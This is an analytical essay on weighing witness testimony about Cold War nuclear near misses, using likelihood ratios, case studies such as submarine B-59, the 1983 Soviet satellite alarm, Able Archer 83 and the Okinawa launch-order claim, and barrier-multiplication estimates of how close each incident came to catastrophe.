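### Reasons to shape the story

Witnesses may misreport events they remember correctly, and memory experiments cannot detect this. Theodore Sorensen, President Kennedy's speechwriter, edited *Thirteen Days*, Robert Kennedy's posthumous memoir of the Cuban missile crisis. Thomas Blanton, director of the National Security Archive, wrote in 1997 that Sorensen had admitted cutting the diary's references to an explicit deal to remove American missiles from Turkey in return for the Soviet withdrawal from Cuba. The cut was loyal to both brothers and preserved the story that the president had won by standing firm. Robert Kennedy had his own reason to keep the deal secret. He told the Soviet ambassador that a document recording it "could cause irreparable harm to my political career."

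Other witnesses want to influence current policy. In the early 1980s, Robert McNamara and McGeorge Bundy were alarmed by what they saw as President Reagan's willingness to risk nuclear confrontation, and they warned the public that American nuclear superiority had not resolved the 1962 crisis. They may well have been right, but they were also trying to persuade people.

A witness may have a motive to exaggerate the danger or to play it down. Disarmament campaigners, authors with a book to sell, and people who say they personally prevented a war all benefit from a frightening story. A general who has to defend the safety of the arsenal has reason to make an incident sound minor, and a loyal subordinate may leave out an order that would disgrace his commander. Hellman (2022), in *Sixty Years After the Cuban Missile Crisis*, likewise warns that participants sometimes had reason to play down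 the risk in 1962 and sometimes to exaggerate it.

A self-interested account can still be informative. *The Cuban Missile Crisis at 60* calls Nikita Khrushchev's memoirs self-serving but credits them with the first glimpse of Soviet internal politics. The most useful parts of such an account are usually those that don't serve its author's interests.

Bias from motives is also harder to average out than slips of memory. Ten former colleagues will probably forget different details, so comparing their accounts exposes many of the errors. But if all ten want to protect the same president, their accounts can agree and still mislead. A witness with the opposite motive, such as an official from the other side, is a better check.

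### Putting a number on credibility

An analyst can combine these considerations using a likelihood ratio. Suppose an officer reports that his crew received a mistaken launch order. Before hearing the report, the analyst thought there was a 1% chance that this had happened to that crew, or odds of 1 to 99. The analyst judges that the officer would have a 50% chance of telling the story if it were true and a 2% chance if it were false. The likelihood ratio is 50/2, or 25, so the odds rise to 25 to 99, a probability of about 20%.

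A motive to tell the story affects the second of those percentages. If the officer is promoting a memoir, the analyst might raise the chance of a false story from 2% to 10%. The ratio then falls to 5, and the probability rises only to about 5%. The same reasoning applies to denials. If a loyal commander is 80% likely to deny an order that was given, and certain to deny one that wasn't, his denial has a ratio of 0.8. It lowers a probability of 20% only to about 17%.

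Now suppose a second crew member tells the same story without having heard the first account, and that he is five times as likely to tell it if it is true as if it is false. The odds become 125 to 99, a probability of about 56%. If he had read the first account, his report would raise the probability much less. Reading it would have given him the details and perhaps the memory, so he might repeat a true story with a probability of 50% and a false one with a probability of 45%. The ratio is then about 1.1, and the probability rises only from 20% to 22%.

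Two witnesses' accounts can also be dependent even if the witnesses never spoke to each other. If both saw the same misleading signal on the same screen, their agreement confirms that the signal appeared, but not what caused it.

The starting probability matters as much as the witness, as this table shows.

| Probability before any report | Ratio of 5 | Ratio of 25 | Ratio of 125 |
|---|---|---|---|
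| 0.1% | 0.5% | 2.4% | 11% |
| 1% | 4.8% | 20% | 56% |
| 10% | 36% | 74% | 93% |

Nobody has measured these ratios for nuclear veterans, so they remain judgments. The experiments suggest giving each claim its own ratio. A witness's statement that an alarm occurred might deserve a high ratio, their recollection of an order's exact words a lower one, and their impression of how close everyone felt to war the lowest.

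An analyst can also weight an account by the probability that it is true, so that an incident with a 20% chance of being real counts as a fifth of a near miss. Similarly, Hellman suggests a probability of around 25% that the Soviet submarine's nuclear torpedo would have been used, but only "if these reports are correct," so any doubt about the reports should reduce that figure.

### When thousands of people could tell the story

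The calculation above assumes that the analyst picked the officer first and then heard his story. In practice, the analyst learns of the officer because of his story. Thousands of people worked with nuclear weapons during the Cold War, and the public hears only from the few with something dramatic to report, such as John Bordne, a US Air Force veteran who described a mistaken launch order on Okinawa.

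Suppose 5,000 people were in a position to tell such a story, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of telling a false one through confusion, exaggeration or invention. The chance that none of them does is 0.9999⁵⁰⁰⁰, or about 61%, which leaves a 39% chance of at least one false story. The story should be judged by this 39% chance that somebody would tell one if nothing had happened, not by the 1 in 10,000 chance for any one person.

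Suppose also that a real incident would have a 50% chance of producing a true account by now. The chance of hearing at least one story, true or false, would then be about 70% if an incident had occurred and 39% if none had, a ratio of only 1.8. An analyst who began with a 1% probability that an incident had occurred should end up below 2% after hearing a story.

Comparing the 50% with the 1 in 10,000 to get a ratio of 5,000 would be a mistake, because that ratio applies to one particular man's story, and the probability that the incident happened to his crew, out of all the crews, was tiny to begin with.

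An account is much stronger evidence when other information has already narrowed the search. Suppose there is already some evidence in a maintenance log that something went wrong at one base on one night, when only 20 people were on duty. The chance that at least one of them would tell a false story is about 0.2%. With the same 50% chance of a true account, an account is about 250 times as likely if the event happened as if it didn't, which is enough to raise a probability of 1% to about 72%. A second independent account from the same crew helps for a similar reason. One false story among 5,000 people would not be surprising, but two matching false stories from the same small crew would be, unless the witnesses influenced each other or made the same mistake.

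### What Kennedy's odds are worth

Some witnesses report a probability as well as an event. The best-known example is President Kennedy's estimate that the odds of war in 1962 were "somewhere between one out of three and even." Hellman traces it to page 705 of Sorensen's book *Kennedy*, published in 1965. By then the crisis was almost three years past and Kennedy was dead, so he could not confirm or explain the figure.

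Later writers have repeated the number with small changes. Blanton gives it as one-in-three odds of *nuclear* war. Foreign Affairs' *The Cuban Missile Crisis at 50* presents it as what Kennedy thought "during the standoff," without mentioning that he gave the figure afterward. The Harvard Gazette (2007) attributes the same range to historians judging in hindsight. A reader who saw all of these might count several independent estimates, but they all come from one remark that one aide reported.

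Sorensen was close to Kennedy and had little reason to invent a figure, so Kennedy probably said something like it. But Sorensen had already shown that he would edit the record out of loyalty. The Harvard Gazette also reports that he credited the peaceful outcome to Kennedy's statecraft rather than luck, and long odds make that statecraft look more impressive.

Even if Kennedy was quoted perfectly, it would still be unclear what his number measured. He knew better than anyone what he himself was prepared to do. Dean Rusk, his secretary of state, revealed in 1987 that Kennedy had been willing to propose a public trade of the missiles in Turkey for those in Cuba if the crisis had gone on much longer. But Kennedy did not know about the tactical warheads in Cuba or the nuclear torpedoes on the submarines, and he could only guess at Khrushchev's intentions. The hidden weapons made the crisis more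 dangerous than he realized, though Khrushchev's readiness to back down may have made it less so.

Kennedy's advisers had much of the same information but reached very different conclusions. Bundy's estimate of 1 in 100 is less than a thirtieth of Kennedy's, while McNamara "feared I might never live to see another Saturday night." They may have disagreed partly because they were answering different questions, since a war with the Soviet Union would not necessarily have become a nuclear exchange. But a gap that wide suggests the estimates depended heavily on who gave them.

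We cannot tell from events who was right. Fischhoff points out that nobody could refute a claim that the chance of thermonuclear war in the 1960s was zero, or 7%, or 98.6%, and that the only answer known to be wrong is 100%. A weather forecaster who says "one in three" has a record of hundreds of days that others can check. Kennedy had no such record for nuclear crises, and neither did Khrushchev, who according to War on the Rocks put the risk of conflict over Berlin in 1961 at less than 5%.

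Kennedy's odds are therefore good evidence that he was frightened but weak evidence about closeness, c. Suppose a president has a 60% chance of giving odds that high after a crisis that really was very dangerous, and a 30% chance after one that only felt that way. The likelihood ratio is 2, so an analyst who initially thought the two kinds of crisis equally likely would now put the probability that this one was very dangerous at about 67%. That modest shift does not justify using one in three as the value of c. Fear may also have reduced the danger by making Kennedy more careful, although *The unbearable lightness of luck* disputes the common assumption that nuclear weapons automatically produce that kind of caution.

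### Witnesses and documents in one room

Critical oral history is an attempt to correct testimony while the witnesses are still alive. James Blight, Janet Lang and David Welch developed it in the 1980s and 1990s. The History and Public Policy Program's *Critical Oral History Conference Series*, now at the University of Maryland, lists its three ingredients as declassified documents, former officials, and scholars who question the officials. According to UNH Magazine's *Wage Peace, Not War*, decision-makers from all sides of a crisis talk for several days without scripts or prepared papers, and the scholars and documents act as checks on memories that may be faulty or self-serving.

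The first conference on the missile crisis, in 1987, brought together members of Kennedy's inner circle. According to UNH Magazine, the organizers realized they also needed to know what the other side had felt, and held five more over the next 15 years.

The method is particularly good at revealing what each side wrongly believed about the other. Fidel Castro said in January 1992 that in 1962 he had believed "we would disappear." The Nation's *The Cuban Missile Crisis at 55* explains that Washington had made no such decision, and argues that Castro's mistaken certainty greatly raised the risk of the catastrophe he expected. American files could show what Washington had decided, but not that Castro was acting on the opposite assumption.

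The conferences also help to correct private memories, to some extent, as films helped to correct memories of public facts in the September 11 study. A former official who misremembers a meeting may have the minutes in front of him and an old adversary across the table. Documents cannot restore a lost memory, as the Challenger students showed, but they can keep an error from being repeated unchallenged in the next book.

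This depends on having the documents. Blanton notes that the sessions had to rely on largely uncorroborated recollections from Soviet veterans and their children. By September 1994, he adds, the Russian archives had released only 700 pages on the crisis. *What's so Critical About Critical Oral History?* (2024) reports that Mark Kramer, who had doubted General Gribkov's disclosures, praised the method's originality but objected that participants could misremember or try to shape how others interpreted the past.

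Another drawback of the format is that witnesses are no longer independent after spending days together hearing one another's stories and reading the same papers. If two of them agree afterward, the second account may have a likelihood ratio close to 1, whereas before the conference it might have had a ratio of 5.

Interviewing witnesses before showing them documents avoids much of this problem. For *What's so Critical About Critical Oral History?*, the researcher interviewed six retired Finnish officials and one American diplomat about efforts to mediate the Nagorno-Karabakh conflict in 1995 and 1996. The interviewees first told the story in their own way. They then saw documents they had written at the time, and the researcher watched how they revised their accounts. Recording each person separately before any group meeting would also help keep the accounts independent, and participants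 could then examine the differences at a conference.

It is too late to do this for the leaders of 1962. *The unbearable lightness of luck* notes that the last elite witness of the missile crisis has died. Newly released documents may still contradict what those leaders said, but nobody can ask the leaders to explain.

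## Five nuclear accounts checked against the records

Historians have re-examined a few famous near misses closely enough to test the original testimony. The five cases below involve a submarine, a warning satellite, a military exercise, a research rocket and a missile base. In each case it matters who made the claim and how long after the event, what other witnesses and documents add, what is still disputed, and whether checking made the event look more or less dangerous.

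### Submarine B-59, 1962

The Soviet Union sent four diesel submarines toward Cuba in October 1962, each carrying one nuclear torpedo. US Navy ships hunted one of them, B-59, until it surfaced on the night of October 27. *Did You Know?* (The National Interest, 2020) gives the popular version, in which the captain and the political officer agreed to fire the torpedo. Their agreement would normally have been enough, but Vasily Arkhipov, the submarine brigade's chief of staff, happened to be aboard and refused his consent.

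The story comes from Vadim Orlov, who headed B-59's radio intercept unit. The journalist Alexander Mozgovoi interviewed Orlov and published the story in a Russian newspaper in 1995, 33 years after the event. It became widely known in 2002, when Mozgovoi's *The Cuban Samba of the Quartet of Foxtrots* appeared and Orlov spoke at a conference in Havana. Orlov's account includes no veto. In it, Captain Valentin Savitsky shouted that they would die but sink the Americans, then "was able to rein in his wrath" and decided to surface after consulting Arkhipov and the political officer.

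Arkhipov spoke about the incident in public only once, at a Moscow conference in 1997. The National Security Archive (2022) published the first English translation of his talk. He described American planes passing 20 to 30 meters above the submarine, searchlights, depth charges and more than 300 rounds of cannon fire. Savitsky had just climbed to the conning tower and was blinded and shocked. Arkhipov said a captain in that state could have ordered an emergency dive, after which nobody aboard would have doubted that they were at war. He did not mention his own role, and he used the word "nuclear" only when citing Mozgovoi's headline.

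Arkhipov resented the newspaper story, which he considered part of an effort to defame the Soviet military, but he did not deny it in his talk. The National Security Archive treats the talk as implicit confirmation. This seems right, because a witness who dislikes a story and still does not contradict it gives it some support. To use invented figures, suppose he would have flatly denied a false story 80% of the time and a true one 40% of the time. His failure to deny it would then be three times as likely if the story was true (60% against 20%).

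Ryurik Ketov, who commanded another of the four submarines, gave a third version in 2012 to Svetlana Savranskaya, a historian at the Archive. Ketov said that Savitsky thought the war had started and called for an urgent dive and for the nuclear torpedo. Savitsky could not get below quickly because a signaling officer and his equipment were blocking the narrow stairway. Arkhipov, still on the tower, saw that the Americans were signaling and not attacking, and called the captain back. The order never reached the officer in charge of the torpedo.

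These accounts differ on the order of events. Orlov places the outburst before the submarine surfaced, while Ketov places it afterward. Two more officers from B-59 later supported the claim that Savitsky called for the torpedo, but none of these four men witnessed the exchange on the tower. Savitsky died before the 1997 conference, and Arkhipov died before Mozgovoi's book came out.

Documents confirm the circumstances on B-59 but not the reported order to ready its nuclear torpedo. A Soviet planning report from September 1962 assigns one nuclear torpedo to each submarine. The deck logs of US destroyers record the practice depth charges the ships used as signals and B-59's surfacing on the evening of October 27. The submarine commanders' own draft report, written that December, does not mention an incident on B-59. The National Security Archive infers that the commanders meant to keep the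 incident secret. That is plausible, but the report would also mention no incident if none had happened.

Even without the veto, the checked account makes the missile crisis look more dangerous than it did before 1995. *New sources on the role of Soviet submarines* (Savranskaya, 2005) found that poor communications and failing equipment might have led Soviet commanders to consider using nuclear weapons more than once, and that US forces did not know about this threat. Soviet crews had custody of their nuclear torpedoes at sea, and according to Podvig, Soviet weapons still lacked devices to block unauthorized use. Ketov's version is less dramatic than the popular one because the order was not acted on, but it is hardly more comforting, since the outcome in it depends partly on a man standing in a stairway.

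### The satellite alarm of September 1983

On the night of September 26, 1983, a Soviet satellite warning system reported a missile launch from the United States and, a few minutes later, several more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer at the satellite command center south of Moscow. His crew checked the equipment and software and found no fault, but the satellite's visual image showed no launch. Petrov reported the warning as a false alarm. In the standard account, his judgment prevented a nuclear war.

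General Yuri Votintsev, who had commanded the Soviet missile defense forces, described the alarm in a memoir published in 1993, ten years afterward. According to Votintsev, a high-level commission investigated and reported to the defense minister that the software had misread the satellite's signal in difficult lighting. Petrov explained his reasoning in later interviews. He thought a surprise attack unlikely, he expected a real one to involve far more than a handful of missiles, and he knew that the new system might be unreliable. The military had accepted it for service only nine months before the alarm.

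Nobody seriously disputes that the alarm happened or that Petrov called it false. The dispute is about what would have followed if he had called it real. Podvig answers this by reconstructing the steps between an alarm and a Soviet launch:

1. The satellite center sent its warning to the command post of the early-warning army. From there it went to the air defense headquarters and then to the General Staff, which ran the armed forces. Some alarms apparently traveled all the way up automatically.
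2. The General Staff's duty officer set up a conference call over a secure network called Kavkaz. It probably had to include the head of the Communist Party, the defense minister and the chief of the General Staff.
3. If they agreed, they used portable terminals, the "nuclear briefcases" (called Cheget), to send a preliminary command. In peacetime the launch system was physically unable to carry out a launch order, and this command made it able to.
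4. The General Staff then waited for confirmation of the attack, which would normally be the detection of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory.
5. Only then could the leaders issue a launch order, and they could still decide against it.

The preliminary command was therefore not a launch order, but it did allow a reserve command post to order a launch if the post detected nuclear explosions and lost contact with both the leadership and the General Staff's command center. Podvig thinks people would still have had to make that decision. Soviet officials discussed a fully automatic mode in the 1980s but never adopted it.

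Waiting for explosions suited Soviet circumstances. The country had no radars close to the United States, so its leaders would have had very little time to act on a warning. They also expected to have enough missiles left after an attack to retaliate. According to one Soviet document that Podvig cites, planners assumed that only about 15% of mobile launchers would survive, and that these could still destroy 80 targets in the United States.

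Podvig concludes that the 1983 alarm apparently reached the General Staff without Petrov's confirmation, and that officers there would probably have recognized it as false. The worst they could have done was obtain a preliminary command, and he finds no evidence that they considered even that. The Soviet record is so thin that this lack of evidence is weak support by itself, but similar incidents support his argument. In January 1978, while showing his equipment to a visiting party official, the commander of a radar site in the Far East ran a training program without telling his superiors. The program produced an apparent Chinese missile attack on the displays at every higher command center, including the General Staff's. The early-warning army canceled the alarm about seven minutes before the imaginary missiles were due to land. In March 1979, a radar system reported calibration data on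 a US missile as a real attack. Neither alarm led the Soviet military to start its launch procedure.

The evidence for the command sequence is itself partly late testimony. Podvig relies on a 2003 book by Valery Yarynich and on his own 2002 interview with Gennady Khromov, who told him that designers wanted an unauthorized launch to be no more likely than a catastrophic asteroid collision. A CIA report obtained by the National Security Archive (2025) is some contrary evidence. It attributes to Soviet doctrine a strong bias toward striking first on a massive scale once Soviet leaders judged NATO nuclear use to be imminent. The Archive treats the report as proof that the Soviet Union planned to launch on warning, but Soviet leaders could have planned for a first strike in that situation and still distrusted a single satellite on an otherwise quiet night.

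Checking has made this event look less dangerous. Petrov's judgment was correct and probably useful, but several barriers remained behind him.

Podvig's wider survey supports the same conclusion. He separates false alarms, which could lead to war, from accidents that could cause a nuclear explosion but probably not a war. The Soviet Union lost three submarines at sea with 25 nuclear weapons aboard, and two missiles exploded in their silos in 1967. In 1977, a missile blew up while a crew in Kamchatka was loading it onto a submarine, and its warhead landed undamaged in the water. These accidents were serious but add very little to the risk of war between great powers.

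In his account, false alarms did not escalate partly because operators knew their equipment was unreliable. Of the roughly thirty command centers that received the mistaken alert order in the mid-1970s, only one obeyed it. A more reliable system would produce fewer false alarms, but officers would be more inclined to believe each one. The near-miss rate, λ, would fall while closeness, c, rose, so yearly risk could rise or fall.

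Podvig's reassurance also applies mainly to the Soviet period. Since 2020, Russia's published doctrine has allowed nuclear use after Russia receives reliable data on a ballistic missile launch, before anything has exploded. Podvig doubts that actual procedures have changed much, but says a move to launching on warning would make false alarms more dangerous.

### Able Archer 83

In November 1983, NATO held Able Archer 83, an annual exercise in which headquarters staff practiced the procedures for moving from conventional to nuclear war. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for Britain, reported that Moscow had feared the exercise was cover for a real attack. His story became public in 1988 in a book about Soviet defectors. He expanded on it in 1990, recalling an urgent telegram from Moscow that arrived on November 8 or 9, though he could not remember which.

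The strongest official support comes from a 1990 report by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, an independent panel that advises the White House. The National Security Archive obtained the once top-secret report in 2015. After its staff conducted more than 75 interviews, the board had "little doubt" that the Soviets had been genuinely worried. It thought at least some Soviet forces had apparently been preparing to preempt or counter a NATO strike.

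The historian Simon Miles disagrees in *The War Scare That Wasn't*. He points out that the board worked almost entirely from Western sources, which can show what Western officials believed about Soviet fears but not what Soviet leaders feared. He searched the archives of the Soviet Union's former allies instead. The East German military knew the exercise's script beforehand and did not think it reflected NATO's real intentions. Czechoslovak military intelligence gave the exercise barely more than a page. The Soviet Politburo's first two meetings after the exercise dealt mostly with domestic matters. An alert among Soviet-bloc forces ended on November 9, the day the exercise moved to simulated nuclear strikes, when a frightened military should have been most alert.

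Miles also gives less importance to RYaN, a KGB project to detect preparations for a nuclear attack, which is supposed to have caused the alarm in Moscow. In 1983 it was still a research project in a KGB institute, and its list of 292 warning signs was not final until 1986.

Many Soviet officers later denied there had been a war scare. Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, who had been the second-ranking officer of the General Staff, dismissed Gordievsky's claims in 1991 as "self-serving falsifications." These denials deserve less weight than the archives, because some of the interviews took place 24 years after the event and few generals want to say that a routine exercise frightened them. The date the alert ended is better evidence, because an officer's later pride could not have affected it.

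Newer releases have strengthened one part of the story, the evidence of a Soviet alert. In 2021, the State Department published a memo that Lieutenant General Leonard Perroots wrote in January 1989, just before he retired. Perroots had been intelligence chief for US air forces in Europe during the exercise. According to the memo, the Soviet 4th Air Army issued an alert that included preparations for the immediate use of nuclear weapons. Insider's *A NATO war game had the Soviet Union readying for nuclear war* (2021) adds that one squadron in each fighter-bomber regiment in East Germany went on 30-minute alert. One squadron asked to fly without its electronic jamming equipment because of an unexpected weight and balance problem, and US analysts suspected the squadron was loading an unfamiliar set of weapons.

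Miles (2021), in *The Mythical War Scare of 1983*, replies that this does not prove the aircraft carried nuclear bombs. During the exercise, Perroots told his commander that there was too little evidence to justify raising the US alert level. According to Miles, Perroots changed his mind years later because he learned of Gordievsky's report, not because he had new information about Soviet forces. Perroots's memo then prompted the board's investigation. Gordievsky, Perroots and the board are therefore not independent sources for a Soviet war scare. Only the intercepted signals about the air alert are separate evidence.

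On the other side, the National Security Archive cites a confidential Soviet General Staff article from February 1984, which described NATO's 1983 exercises as so realistic that it was hard to distinguish training from preparation for a large-scale attack. The article appeared three months after the event and was intended for other officers, not foreign readers, so it is harder to dismiss than a memoir. But it covers a whole year of exercises, and military staffs have reasons to emphasize the threat they face.

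Contemporary records contain mistakes too. A British intelligence report from March 1984 dates the exercise to November 2–11, and a historian's article later gave the same dates. *Able Archer 83 Less Frightening Than Many Have Claimed* (Unredacted, 2017), a letter correcting the article, cites a US Air Force report written after the exercise to show that the dates are wrong.

The matter may now be harder to settle. The National Security Archive reported in November 2025 that the State Department had removed 15 pages on Able Archer, including the Perroots memo, from its official online history without notice. The removal came after the CIA won a court case over releasing the original memo. The Archive had kept copies of the pages and published them. This is the first known case of the department withdrawing declassified documents from the series, so researchers cannot assume a disclosure is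 permanent.

Checking the records has made it seem much less likely that Soviet leaders were close to ordering a nuclear strike, but more likely that some air units went on an unusual alert. The remaining danger was that the United States might have responded with an alert of its own. Two senior CIA officials accepted in 1989 that another officer in Perroots's position might have recommended one, with "serious escalatory consequences." Nobody knows how likely a US alert was, or whether the Soviet side would then have escalated further.

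### The Norwegian rocket, 1995

On January 25, 1995, American and Norwegian scientists launched a research rocket from northern Norway to study the upper atmosphere. A Russian early-warning radar detected it, and the system apparently raised an alarm. The next day, President Boris Yeltsin told reporters that he had used his "little black case" for the first time. He said he had immediately contacted the defense ministry and his commanders and tracked the missile for its whole flight.

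Yeltsin's claim became one of the most quoted facts about nuclear risk. The Nuclear Museum describes the incident as the only known time a Russian leader has activated the nuclear briefcase. US European Command (EUCOM) published a history item stating that Russia almost launched a nuclear attack. Russia Matters' *This Week in History* (2020) quotes a former CIA official who called the incident the most dangerous moment of the nuclear missile age.

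Podvig thinks the briefcase scene probably did not happen that day. He found no knowledgeable, disinterested source who confirmed that anyone had activated the terminals, and cites a 2015 report by the political scientist Benoît Pelopidas on an oral-history workshop held twenty years after the incident. He also cites a 2014 letter from the nuclear analyst Bruce Blair as evidence that officials demonstrated the briefcase to Yeltsin the following day. A letter written 19 years later is weak evidence, and a former Russian diplomat quoted by Russia Matters said that the alert had reached the briefcase. But Yeltsin had a clear reason to embellish, because he was fighting an unpopular war in Chechnya and gained from looking in command.

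Other early reports were unreliable too. On the day of the launch, Interfax reported a claim that Russian defenses had shot the rocket down. Russia had no missile defenses in the region, and the agency withdrew the story about an hour later.

The cause of the alarm is fairly clear. Norway had announced the launch in advance, but the notice probably never reached the radar operators, and the rocket was much larger than any previously launched from that site. Norway later changed its notification procedures. R. James Woolsey, a former CIA director, told Congress that the launch had caused "some sort of alert" but not a full strategic one.

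Even if Yeltsin did open the briefcase, he and his commanders could only have sent a preliminary command, and no account of that day includes such a command. BBC's *'Somebody perhaps decided to test us'* (2026) quotes Podvig rating the incident three out of ten for seriousness. The Russian nuclear expert Vladimir Dvorkin saw no danger. The incident looks considerably less dangerous after checking.

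Yeltsin's case also shows why analysts should judge the claim and not just the witness. He turned out to be right about the Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak, an admission that embarrassed his own country, but his statement about the briefcase is probably wrong, and it made him look good.

### The Okinawa launch order, 1962

John Bordne served on a US Air Force missile crew on Okinawa, which was then under American control. In 2015, he described receiving a mistaken order to launch nuclear missiles in the early hours of October 28, 1962, more than 52 years earlier. Ota (2015) reported the story for the Japanese news agency Kyodo in *U.S. Veterans Reveal 1962 Nuclear Close Call Dodged in Okinawa*. Bordne said that a coded order went out by radio to all four missile sites on the island, each with eight nuclear cruise missiles, and that the codes matched those his crew had received in advance.

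According to Bordne, the crew then read out their targets and found that only one of their four missiles was aimed at Russia. They wondered why they should attack countries that had nothing to do with the crisis. A launch order should also have required the highest alert level, meaning war, but the alert was one step below it. The launch officer, Captain Bassett, halted the procedure and eventually established that the order was an error.

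*The Okinawa Missiles of October* (Tovish, 2015) brought the story to a much wider audience, with a more dramatic scene. In this version, a lieutenant at another site, whose missiles were all aimed at Russia, told his crew to go ahead with the launch, and Bassett sent men to stop them, by shooting if necessary. Tovish interviewed Bordne for three hours, read a chapter of his unpublished memoir and exchanged more than 50 emails with him. He warned readers that Bordne had heard only one side of the phone call on which this scene depends, and he called the story terrifying "if borne out as true." Three days later, The Intercept left out that condition in its headline, *How One Air Force Captain Saved the World From Accidental Nuclear War* (2015).

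One other veteran supported Bordne's account to Ota, but anonymously, so outsiders cannot tell whether he remembered the order independently. The other veterans Ota quotes remembered the tension of that week but had no direct knowledge of a launch order.

George Mindling, who worked on the same type of missile in Germany and co-wrote a history of it, does not believe Bordne's story. In *Near Nuclear Launch* (2025), which he wrote in January 2016, he reports finding no record that Pacific forces ever reached the alert level Bordne described. He asked about the story at a veterans' reunion that included members of Bordne's missile group, and nobody there had heard it. Carlo Croce, a former launch officer on Okinawa, told him that crews had no launch keys, received no codes mid-shift, and did not know their targets.

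Bordne could easily have misremembered the alert level. If it was really lower, a launch order would have been even more suspicious, so the error would not disprove the rest of his account. Croce's objection about targets is far more damaging. If crews did not know where their missiles were aimed, they could not have noticed that three of the four targets made no sense, and that discovery is the turning point of the story. But Croce served on Okinawa from 1965 to 1966, and procedures might have changed by then.

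The story's history also counts against it. Tovish's article presents Bordne as silent for more than five decades, until the Air Force gave him permission to speak. But Bordne told Mindling the story in 2006 and 2007, when Mindling was researching his book. Mindling left it out because he could not verify it, and he does not remember Bordne mentioning the armed confrontation at the time.

The silence of other witnesses is evidence against Bordne's story. His account implies that eight crews received the order. If each had seven members, like his, 55 other people would have known about it. If each of them had a 5% chance of saying so by 2015, independently of the others, the chance that no more than one would come forward is about 23%. With a 10% chance each, it falls to about 2%. If the order never existed, almost certainly no more than one would. The evidence is weaker than these figures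 suggest, however, because secrecy rules could have kept all 55 quiet together.

Mindling accepts that something unusual may have happened on Bordne's shift but suspects that fading memory exaggerated it. That seems the most reasonable conclusion on present evidence. Ota reports that Bordne's memoir draws on a diary, and an entry from that night would be stronger evidence than anything he said in 2015. Until such evidence appears, an analyst should count Okinawa as a small fraction of a near miss.

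### Which parts held up

| Case | Main witness and delay | Well supported | Doubtful | Apparent danger after checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B-59, 1962 | Orlov, 33 years | Nuclear torpedo aboard; US signaling charges; forced surfacing | Wording and timing of the order; Arkhipov's veto | Higher than before 1995, lower than in the popular story |
| Satellite alarm, 1983 | Votintsev, 10 years; Petrov later | Alarm; Petrov's report; inquiry | That Petrov alone prevented a war | Lower |
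| Able Archer, 1983 | Gordievsky, 5 years | Unusual alert of some Soviet air units | Fear among Soviet leaders; nuclear weapons on aircraft | Lower for the leadership, higher for the air units |
| Norwegian rocket, 1995 | Yeltsin, 1 day | Launch; radar detection | Use of the briefcase that day | Much lower |
| Okinawa, 1962 | Bordne, 52 years | Missiles and crews on the island | The launch order itself | Much lower |

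The best-supported claims concern physical events that someone else also had reason to record, such as a submarine surfacing or a radar detecting a rocket. Claims about what another government was thinking had less support, because the witness was usually guessing. Claims that one person prevented a catastrophe had the least. Arkhipov, Petrov and Bassett have each been credited with saving the world, but that claim depends on what would have happened without him, which no witness can remember.

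Four of these five incidents still count as near misses in some form, but most of the testimony about how close they came to causing war needed correcting. An analyst who accepted all the testimony would probably overestimate the yearly risk.

How long a witness waited to speak was a poor guide to accuracy. Yeltsin spoke after one day and was probably wrong, while Orlov spoke after 33 years and was at least partly right. It mattered more whether the witness gained from the story and whether the other side's records could contradict it.

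These five famous cases are not a random sample. Chatham House chose three of them for its case studies, and writers return to them because the original stories were dramatic. Suppose witnesses overstate danger exactly as often as they understate it, but only the overstated stories become famous. Historians would then find less danger than reported in every famous case, even though witnesses were accurate on average, and few historians would check the understated incidents. The tactical warheads in Cuba are an exception, since checking made the danger look greater. Applying the average reduction from these five cases to an obscure report that nobody has yet examined would therefore be a mistake.

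## How close a near miss came

Closeness, c, is the probability that a near miss would have become the catastrophe. Because this probability is counterfactual, an analyst cannot find it in an archive and has to estimate it from what could still have prevented the catastrophe.

How close a near miss came depends on which facts the analyst holds fixed. If every detail stays the same, so does the outcome, and c is zero for every near miss. The analyst therefore has to choose a moment, hold fixed everything that had happened by then, and let the rest vary.

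The choice of moment also has to match the way the analyst counts near misses. Suppose that a bomber carrying nuclear weapons crashes every two years on average, that one crash in ten sends a bomb the signal to fire, and that the bomb's last safety switch then fails 5% of the time. An analyst who counts crashes has λ = 0.5 and c = 0.5%, while one who counts only firing signals has λ = 0.05 and c = 5%. Both get a 0.25% yearly risk of an accidental explosion. An analyst with a long list of accidents and one vivid story about a switch could easily take λ from the first count and c from the second, which gives 2.5%, ten times too high.

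### Multiplying the barriers

A barrier is a device, procedure or human decision that must fail before an incident becomes a catastrophe. To estimate c, the analyst lists the barriers that remained at the chosen moment and multiplies their chances of failing:

c = P(first fails) × P(second fails, given that the first has) × P(third fails, given that the first two have) × …

Each safeguard's chance of failing has to be estimated given that the earlier ones have already failed. According to Tertrais (2015), in *How Relevant is Nuclear Deterrence Today?*, two different types of sensor have to confirm any American alert of a nuclear attack, and a conference of officers then decides whether to contact political leaders. Suppose, with invented figures, that one type of sensor reports an attack that isn't happening, and that the other type would wrongly agree 1% of the time. Because both types of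 sensor agreed, the officers might then miss the error 50% of the time. A president whose sensors and officers all reported an attack might order a launch 20% of the time. Closeness is 0.01 × 0.5 × 0.2, or 0.1%.

Suppose the analyst instead uses each barrier's overall record. The officers miss only 2% of all false alarms, because most are obvious, and a president would launch after only 1% of all alarms. The product is 0.01 × 0.02 × 0.01, or 2 in a million, which is 500 times lower. But these rates describe ordinary alarms, so they don't apply to an alarm that has already fooled two kinds of sensor.

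A common cause, such as a fire, the loss of a shared power supply or a war scare, can also make all the barriers fail at once. In the next table, each barrier has an assumed overall failure rate of 10%, and the share of failures due to a common cause varies.

| Chance of a common cause that defeats every barrier | c with three barriers | c with four barriers |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| 1% | 1.1% | 1.0% |
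| 5% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 10% | 10% | 10% |

A fourth barrier makes the catastrophe ten times less likely if the barriers fail independently, but it makes almost no difference if there is even a 1% chance of a common cause that defeats them all. An engineer who inspected the barriers one at a time would find the same 10% failure rate in either case, so testing them individually cannot reveal the most important number, the chance of a common cause.

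On November 9, 1979, an exercise tape simulating a Soviet attack caused a false alert at NORAD, the command responsible for detecting an attack on North America. Staff mistook the simulation for a real attack. A good simulation is designed to be consistent, so agreement among several displays is weak evidence of a real attack if the same tape is feeding them all.

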